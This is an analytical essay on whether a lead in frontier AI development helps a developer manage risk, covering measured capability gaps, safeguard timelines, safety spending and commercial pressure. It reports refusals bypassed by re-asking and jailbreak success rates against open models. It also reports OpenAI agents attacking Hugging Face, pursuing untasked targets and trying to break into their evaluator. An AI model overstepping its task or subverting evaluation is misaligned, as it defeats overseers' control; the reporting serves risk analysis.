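# Does leading frontier AI development help or hurt a developer's ability to manage risk?

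## What does it mean to be first, and how long do leads last?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial-intelligence models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai follow some months behind. The leading company usually encounters dangerous new abilities before its rivals do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. People who study AI risk disagree about whether being first is good for safety. Some argue that a lead gives the company time to study the danger, knowledge that nobody else has yet, and influence over the rest of the industry. Others argue that revenue, competition and the company's own progress push it to continue despite the danger. Part of the disagreement is about how much time the leading company has,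 which can be measured.

Developers try to set dangerous-capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability, in cyberattack or biology for instance, at which a company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company measures several categories of risk as its models grow and must adopt stricter security and release measures each time a model reaches a threshold.

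Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that spot misuse, ban suspicious accounts, and protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Most of these measures depend on controlling access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, monitoring, filters and bans no longer reach every copy, users can often reverse the refusal training, and the developer cannot take the model back. When DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

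Being able to manage a risk is different from choosing to do so. A company's capacity to manage risk consists of its time, knowledge, staff, computing power and control over who uses the model. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether a company loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can look inside, and whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Careful training and the tools to look inside are part of capacity. Willingness depends on other things, so a company can have an eight-month lead and use none of it to manage risk.

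### Three ways of being ahead

A company can lead in AI by training the best model (whether or not outsiders know about it), selling the best model, or earning the most money. A company that leads in one of these ways often doesn't lead in the others.

Weeks can pass between training a model and selling it, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that, according to the model's system card (the technical report a developer issues with a model), Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026. The February version may have differed from the one the card describes. Anthropic launched the model on 7 April, and only to a limited group. An outsider comparing products during those six weeks would have seen no sign of it.

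Having a model first, or having the best one, does not guarantee the most revenue. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could arguably have seized "the ChatGPT moment" but chose to release its model a little later, which hurt it commercially. This is the company's account of its own restraint, but it describes a case where having a model early earned the developer little. A follower can also win customers with a weaker model by charging less. On the tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

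The lead in unreleased models determines which developer encounters a danger first and which has something worth stealing. Outsiders can misuse a model or learn from its answers only after the developer releases it, so those risks depend on the lead in released models. Revenue pays for chips and staff, including safety staff. Almost all the measurements outsiders can make are of released models.

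### A timeline with two numbers

In the strict sense, a lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leading developer's current capability. Suppose the first developer to cross a dangerous-capability threshold, the first mover, does so at month 0, and a follower crosses it at month L. Suppose also that adequate safeguards take S months to build from month 0, and that the first mover shares them and the follower adopts them the day they are ready. The first mover's slack is then L − S months.

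If the follower is 4 months behind (L = 4) and safeguards take 6 months to develop (S = 6), a second company has a dangerous capability for two months before anyone knows how to contain it. If the lead is 8 months instead, the safeguards are ready two months before the follower reaches the capability, and the leader can use that time to test more, wait, or work on the next model.

A longer lead (L) does not by itself change how long the safety work takes (S), which depends on how hard the safety problem is and how many people and chips the company puts on it. Nor does it determine how long the leader holds back its own model (H). If S is six months and H is three, the leader exposes the public to the model three months before the safety work is done, regardless of how far behind the nearest rival is.

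The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about sharing. If the leader keeps its methods to itself, and the follower starts on its own safeguards only when it arrives, the follower goes S months without them, however large L was. A longer lead then protects the public only by delaying the exposure. An open-weight follower is worse, because users can remove whatever safeguards it adopts, so S may be infinite. The benefit of the lead in that case is time for everyone else to patch their systems. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for cyber defenders.

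L also differs from rival to rival. A leader may be two months ahead of one company and nine months ahead of another. The relevant L is the lead over the closest follower that would not have adequate safeguards when it catches up.

### How long the leads have been

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to put exam-takers on a common scale even when they sat different papers. As scaling01 explains it, each benchmark gets a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope a, which says how sharply scores rise around that point. A model with capability C then has an expected score of

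1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and the fitting procedure looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores on record. A model needs no score on every test, and the scale goes on working after models have maxed out the easier ones.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted about three months. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, the top place changed hands 17 times up to the end of June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports Epoch's analysis.

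Seven weeks is a poor estimate of L, though, because the count includes cases where a developer's new model replaced its own earlier one. Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4, which suggests that a company typically stays on top for closer to three months. Some of the 17 changes may well also be measurement noise among models that were about equally good. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks, while its 90% uncertainty ranges for single models from that period are often at least three points wide. This supports the general finding that the leaders are close together, but it makes the exact count hard to rely on.

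Lags behind the leading group are longer, and more people have measured them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because the lag in months is usually the time between the frontier reaching a score and a follower's new model matching it, while the gap in points is measured to the best model available today. A big jump by the leader therefore widens the gap in points immediately but doesn't change the lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. That matched a GPT-5.4 model that was 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already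 scored 60.

L in the timeline is the time the follower will need to reach what the leader has now. Most published figures measure backward, to when the leader was where the follower is now. The two measures agree if both developers improve at the same steady rate, but they differ when the leader jumps or the follower slows. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated both for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Looking back, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary Epoch-style score that scaling01 calculated, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Looking forward, the trend for Chinese models as a group would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a 90% band of roughly 9 to 14 months. The Mythos score was converted from Anthropic's in-house version of the index, so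 the 11-month figure is an estimate built on another estimate. Still, it is about twice the 4.4 to 5.3 months estimated for K3 looking back.

Measurements are more direct for cyberattacks, one of the fields in which developers set thresholds. AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro through 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack unaided on simulated networks. An attack on one of these, a corporate network of about 20 machines, involves 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, in November 2025. V4-Pro did not get as far as an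 Anthropic model that was weaker than Opus 4.5 and came out seven months before V4-Pro.

AISI estimates from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the attack simulations less because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly stronger than measured. The comparison excludes two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 had produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI has recorded.

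Newer results suggest that the narrowing did not continue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 outperformed earlier open models on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3, the next model in Z.ai's line, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of Epoch's index in October 2026. Epoch and AISI use different measures, so their figures do not establish a trend, but they do show that a model four months behind in general ability can be further behind in the specific ability a threshold covers.

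Chinese models have trailed the United States as a whole by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Public benchmarks may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could come from outside hosting services that run the open models badly.

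Amodei gave his own figures in the November 2026 essay, while explaining why Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports him as saying that American frontier companies are usually at most a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The Spanish-language Diario TI instead has them "sometimes" six to 12 months ahead, which makes that range an occasional lead rather than the usual maximum. Amodei had a reason to stress how close rivals are, since a short gap makes a six-week delay look like a bigger sacrifice, but his figures are consistent with Epoch's.

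If S is 6 months, as in the example, a lead of a few months between American companies leaves no slack. Epoch's average for China leaves one month, and scaling01's forward estimate leaves about five. However, none of these measurements includes a value for S, which surely varies. A misuse filter may take weeks, while securing a company's network against a determined state could take years.

### What release dates conceal

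Nearly all the figures above are based on release dates. If the leader holds a finished model for h₁ months before releasing it, and the follower holds a comparable one for h₂ months, the lead in unreleased models is the gap between the release dates plus h₁ − h₂. If both companies wait equally long, the gap between release dates equals that lead.

American and Chinese developers probably do not wait equally long to release their models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, argues that American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though that figure is a personal estimate. scaling01 would add about one month for the more thorough safety testing in the United States. In the case of Mythos, counting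 from February, when staff first had the model, would lengthen scaling01's forward lead from 11 months to more than 12. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release until June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying in October that this probably used up much of "a several-month model lead".

Release dates can also show a lead where there is none. If two companies finish training their models in December, and one tests for a month before release while the other tests for four, buyers see a three-month lead. This matters most among the American developers, several of which hold models back. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company that looks first is first, and the companies may know little more about each other. I know of no public estimate of the lead in unreleased models between any two of them.

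### Why rivals stay close

American companies' lead over China is smaller than their advantage in computing power would suggest. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American companies have access to about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimates that Chinese companies close about half of that gap, some 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

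Capability grows with each multiplication of computing power, so half of a 16-fold advantage, measured in time, corresponds to a factor of four in computing power. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho similarly guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not enough to close a tenfold gap. Both estimates rely on the same experiments, in which smaller models learned from the answers of DeepSeek's R1 model, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. One model nearly as large as R1, by the number of parameters in use at a time, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 28.9% for the smallest model. The training used about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). MiniMax, another Chinese company, may have drawn 100 billion tokens from Claude.

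Other writers think this explanation is overstated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a stronger model's output gives a follower a good start in reasoning, but denies that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress or that cutting off access would halt that progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the likely effect of the campaigns Anthropic has reported as very mixed. Ho himself notes that a follower still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which provides a rough test of these views. Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collect. Chinese progress should hardly slow if Beren is right, whereas if the Institute for Progress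 is right, the lag should lengthen noticeably unless distillers find a way around the block, as Anthropic expects.

Distillation is only one of the ways a follower gains from having a leader ahead. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. A follower can wait a few months and buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what the leader paid. It can also read about techniques that already work, or steal them. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter export controls, also points to smuggled chips and to Chinese companies' use of American computing power in foreign data centres.

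Much of this literature is about China, and it explains less well why the American companies stay within a few months of one another. The main reason is probably that none of them has a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Ideas also spread among them as researchers change employers and talk to each other, and even the news that something is possible helps rivals decide where to put their effort. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other developers had their own within months, some trained with several times less computing power. In an earlier case, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Ho points out that even a follower who understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train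 a model with it, and the leader would continue to advance in the meantime.

A leader therefore helps to shorten its own lead. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Leads may not stay at their present length. Ho expects companies with more computing power to run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of computing power stays fixed. There is some sign that AI is already speeding up research in this way. According to Diario TI, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had almost doubled over the past year, mainly because the company used its own AI. Diario TI adds that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. If followers get the same boost, L shrinks instead. A follower moving twice as fast covers the same distance in half the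 time, so a four-month lead becomes two months, and work on safeguards has to speed up equally just to keep the slack from shrinking.

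## What can a leading developer do about risk that a follower cannot?

A lead of a few months helps a developer manage risk only if it can use those months to do something a follower could not. People who favour leading say it lets a company study a dangerous model early, give others time to prepare, afford better safeguards, warn governments with evidence and persuade the rest of the industry to follow its example. Only the first two strictly require a lead. The others depend more on money, access or reputation, which a company in second place can also have.

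### Studying the dangerous model

The companies that spend the most on computing power will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with two effects of falling costs. Better chips and algorithms lower the price of any given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also let the biggest spenders get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By the time a capability is that cheap, the largest developers have usually moved on to one that nobody else can afford. Their lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because they cannot improve beyond it.

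For a few months, only the leader has a model with the capabilities people worry about. Its researchers can look for deception in that model, attack its safeguards and try out fixes, while researchers elsewhere have to extrapolate from weaker models. The leader's researchers can also use the model for safety research. A month spent this way is probably worth more than a month spent earlier, since by then they know what a dangerous system looks like.

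However, good studies can take longer than the lead lasts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. In explaining the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. A leader could wait for the results before training its next model. A follower that waits also gets its results, but other developers keep advancing the frontier in the meantime.

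Another problem with using the model as a research assistant is that it may not be trustworthy. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that, according to Dario Amodei, the agents went after targets nobody had given them and tried to break into the system evaluating them. Amodei also admitted that Anthropic understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models. A developer that understands its models so little can't take their safety research on trust, but it can still learn a lot by studying their misbehaviour, provided the models stay contained.

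### The adaptation buffer

The leader can also give other people time to prepare. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer. She distinguishes policies aimed at the moving frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. Often, something that requires a world-class computing cluster can be done on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner concludes that nobody can keep such a capability out of the wrong hands indefinitely without very intrusive controls, and that society should use the delay to become harder to hurt.

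The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when it is widely available. If they foresee it three months before the leader has it, and an openly available model matches the leader five months afterwards, the buffer is eight months. Toner suggests lengthening it by forecasting better and by delaying open releases. Leading developers contribute to forecasting when they run trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. OpenAI warned in the system card for its Deep Research tool that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took that as a sign that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

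Only the first mover can make L zero, by publishing its model's weights at once. A careful company in second place can keep its own weights private, but this protects nobody from a copy of the leader's model already on the internet. I think this is the best argument for wanting a careful company in front.

The leader can also let defenders use its model before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, and in simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The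 10,000 figure is Anthropic's own report on its own programme, and it counts flaws found, which remain useful to attackers until someone fixes them and the people who run the software install the fixes.

Toner does not claim that the buffer will always be long enough. Infrastructure companies may be very slow to change their practices, somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several new threats could arrive together. Defence is harder in biology than in software, because having the better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. Toner sketches measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum vaccines and building up disease monitoring, much of which would surely take longer than five months.

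Most of this work also falls to people outside the company. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which urges more attention to adaptation alongside limits on what models can do, addresses its recommendations to governments, industry, academia and nonprofits. A leader can give hospitals and power companies warning, time and a useful tool, but they have to do the remaining work themselves.

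Toner is also much less hopeful about adaptation as a defence against losing control of an AI system. During its head start, the leader itself is the most likely source of such an accident.

### Paying the safety tax

The safety tax is what a developer gives up by building a system safely instead of building an equally capable one without that care. This may be time, computing power, performance or customers.

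Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the tax into a formula. A developer splits its computing power between performance and safety, and the safety it achieves is

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, X the computing power spent on safety, and p the performance of the system. A and α say how productive safety work is, and θ sets the size of the tax. Suppose α is 0.5. If θ is 1 and the developer doubles performance, it needs four times as much computing power for safety to keep the odds where they were. If θ is 2, it needs 16 times as much. If θ is zero, better performance makes safety no more expensive and there is no tax in this sense. Jensen and colleagues expect something like that in markets where only safe products sell, and give self-driving cars as an example.

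A lead most obviously gives a developer time for safety work. If the safe version of a model takes two months longer to build, a company that is four months ahead can build it and still finish two months before its rival, while a company that is level with its rival would fall two months behind.

A company with a clearly better model should also lose fewer customers when its safety measures annoy them. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block enough legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own, more permissive models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces much of the reply.

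A slightly richer company can spend more on safety, but it won't necessarily do so. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a very large subsidy to one developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals become practically unable to compete and it can spend on safety without worrying about performance. A small subsidy can increase the risk when the safety tax is substantial, because the developer uses much of its cheaper computing power to compete harder. The model measures advantage by the price of computing power, so that advantage can't be translated directly into a lead in months. Still, the result for very large subsidies applies when rivals give up, and American companies a few months apart are nowhere near that point.

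*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that developers in the race between the United States and China are choosing to devote as little as possible to safety. It cites major AI companies that closed their safety teams. These closures are evidence that some companies cut safety spending under competition, but they don't show whether the companies would have kept the teams if they had been further ahead.

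There is some evidence of a leading company shifting resources towards safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, during the six-week delay of its next model, Anthropic transferred dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. It also reports that Anthropic had dealt with over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI points instead to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. Neither list includes the share of the company's computing power that goes to safety, which would be a more useful figure.

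A developer doesn't need the best model to fund safety work. Google could pay for a great deal of it from its advertising business whether its models came first or third. And some safeguards are beyond what any company can provide alone. Anthropic says it could introduce its May 2025 protections at reasonable cost. But it quotes a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expects it to need help from the national security community.

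### Warning governments

A company that has a dangerous model can show it to officials. In July 2025 President Trump warned against stopping AI with "foolish rules". By May 2026 his administration was considering a formal review of new models before release, according to the *New York Times*. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto 2026) calls Anthropic's Mythos Preview the true catalyst for this change, though it also mentions the departure of an official who opposed regulation and growing public concern about AI in both parties. Trump then postponed the order, and the review became voluntary.

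Later warnings achieved less. In September 2026 senior officials spoke with an Anthropic executive about AI risks, but The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that Trump called such fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Two weeks later he and six companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, is weaker than what any of the companies had demanded in public.

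A leading developer's evidence about risk seems to be most persuasive when others can check it. A software engineer can reproduce a flaw that Mythos found, but nobody can safely demonstrate an engineered pandemic. Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty about biological risk left it with a weak case when it asked others to act. It had hoped that crossing one of its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to adopt safeguards too, but says this mostly did not happen.

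Officials also have reason to ask what the leader gains from the rules it wants. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the AI companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through compliance costs. By contrast, Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling any meaningful regulation (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026).

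The company can partly answer such suspicions by letting outsiders produce the evidence. Infobae reports that Amodei promised independent evaluators desks, badges and computers inside Anthropic, and the right to publish findings without the company's editorial control. But once outsiders can produce the evidence, the warning no longer depends much on a careful company being in the lead. The British AISI tests frontier models without training any. It needs access to the best model, which a law could require any leader to provide.

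### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument for leading is that a leader can influence other companies. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them. He says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, and when such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

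He claims that all this is "hugely more effective" when a company at the frontier does it. In a footnote to his November essay, he says that it still works to some extent from behind, so Constantin (2026) overstates his claim in *I take responsibility* by reporting that the strategy only works at the frontier. Anthropic has been less careful than he was, and Calvin's list includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that better.

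The best-documented success in spreading safety practices came while Anthropic was behind. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, midway through GPT-4's year at the top of Epoch AI's index, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies later added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union began to require safety frameworks from frontier developers. This episode shows that a follower can influence other developers, but not how much stronger the effect would have been if Anthropic had been leading. In September 2026, when Anthropic was at or near the front, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Endorsing an essay takes much less effort than writing a policy, so the comparison gives his claim little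 support.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this objection and adds a more serious one. He thinks that the safety practices Anthropic offers as the "top" for others to match are still woefully inadequate, and that by racing to build more powerful systems to set an example, the company encourages others to race as well as to copy its practices. That might be a fair trade if the practices would be good enough once everyone had them, but otherwise the industry moves faster and is still unsafe. Whether one accepts the argument for leading therefore depends a lot on how hard one thinks the safety problem is. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

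Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but worries that rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much a practice matters to recruits, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. Rivals would then tend to copy practices that sound good in an interview, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

Good practices spread unevenly, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, calls the adoption problem in *Don't rely on a race to the top*. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. Pressure to be safer does not guarantee that nobody acts unsafely, and Adler wants regulation to provide that guarantee. Three years after Anthropic's first policy, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with the weak safeguards described above. Chinese developers, the followers against whom a lead matters most, probably lose few recruits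 to Anthropic, so there is little reason to expect the hiring mechanism to affect them.

A prominent company can also lower standards across the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to withhold potentially unsafe models in cases where a rival had already released one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

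### The advantages of coming second

A follower learns a good deal about safety without doing the research itself. It can read how the leader tested its models, copy the filters that worked and skip the ones that failed. If the leader spends six months developing a safeguard and publishes it, the follower only has to implement it.

How readily a developer adopts a safety technique depends on the safety tax, meaning the extra work and lost capability the technique brings. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data to make the model better behaved. The method needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general abilities, and the paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with such a low tax. A leader that invents such a technique lowers the tax for every developer, including those with no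 lead to give up for safety.

The follower can learn from the leader's accidents too. Amodei said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of two things that finally convinced him the industry should slow down. Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents, which he attributed partly to poor filtering of broken training environments. A company that is further behind can read about both companies' incidents and check its own training environments before it reaches that stage.

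A follower can learn from the leader's accidents only if the leader discloses them and people can recover from them. A careful company that drops back to second place gains time and other people's lessons, but it leaves the decision about releasing the first dangerous model to whoever takes the lead. Little is lost if the new leader is also careful, but if it publishes the model's weights immediately, the follower loses that extra time and its better safeguards have no effect on the released model.

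### Where the lead comes from

Two leads of the same length can have quite different effects on risk. Suppose a leader will reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and its rival in month 15, a lead of three months. That lead could double to six months in two ways.

| | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Rival slows down | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
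| Leader speeds up | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |

If the rival slows down by three months, everyone gains three months to prepare before a second company has the capability, and nobody loses preparation time before it first exists. If the leader speeds up by three months instead, it gains three months to work on the actual model, but the danger arrives three months earlier and the rival arrives no later than before. Speeding up could still be worthwhile because work on the actual model is so useful, but that depends on the leader recognising the danger and holding the model back, and on the rival not speeding up in response. If the rival also speeds up by three months, the lead returns to three months and everyone has lost three months of preparation.

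Anthropic supports export controls on chips, refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and tries to stop rivals from training on its models' answers, all of which should slow followers down. It is also trying to move faster itself by buying enormous amounts of computing power and using Claude to speed up its research. An index based on released models would show only the resulting gap, not how much each effort contributed to it.

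## What pushes a leading developer to proceed?

A company can have a lead of several months, know how to use it, and still not slow down. Some of the best evidence about why comes from Anthropic, which published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. A company selling shares must tell investors what could hurt the business, and false statements can bring legal trouble, so Anthropic had less freedom in the prospectus than in an essay. The prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk factors, but Jay Ritter, an expert on such listings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The list is therefore a good guide to what worries Anthropic, but not to how likely any of it is.

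### New models earn most of the money

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A model held back for six months would seem to miss most of the period in which it earns revenue. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with competitors that don't adopt similar ones. It had already delayed training its next base model, and NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals.

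Anthropic has to keep paying its bills while it waits. In November it reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion (The National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*), about 25 times its revenue over the previous 12 months. Much of this is for computing power, and Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that the company must pay for the contracts it can't cancel even if it doesn't use the computing power. Most of its customers have made no comparable commitment, and customers can leave within weeks if a competitor releases a better model. Usage brought in 83% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026), which also cites an analyst's calculation that monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September.

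Rivals also influence when developers release models. In September 2026, a week after Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days later. This doesn't prove that Anthropic cut safety work to meet the date.

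The 80% figure overstates the revenue lost to a delay, though, because most people who use the newest Claude would otherwise have used the previous one. By waiting, Anthropic loses the customers who switch to something better and the extra use that a better model would attract. A company with a clear lead should lose few customers because its old model is still the best on the market, while a company level with its rivals could lose many. The pressure from revenue should therefore weaken as the lead grows, and it is probably strongest among companies a few weeks apart.

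Anthropic could also afford a single pause. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so even losing all its revenue for six weeks would cost it about $8 billion, and it had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June. A permanently slower pace would be harder to afford, because those reserves cover only about 15% of the company's obligations and growth has to pay for the rest.

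Investors who disliked a delay would have trouble stopping it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors. The company is also legally required to balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose. Whether to delay is therefore largely up to the founders. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they would give up more for safety than they are telling investors.

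### The newest model helps to build the next one

A leading developer that holds back a model gives up sales, and if its own researchers can't use the model either, the next one takes longer to build. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

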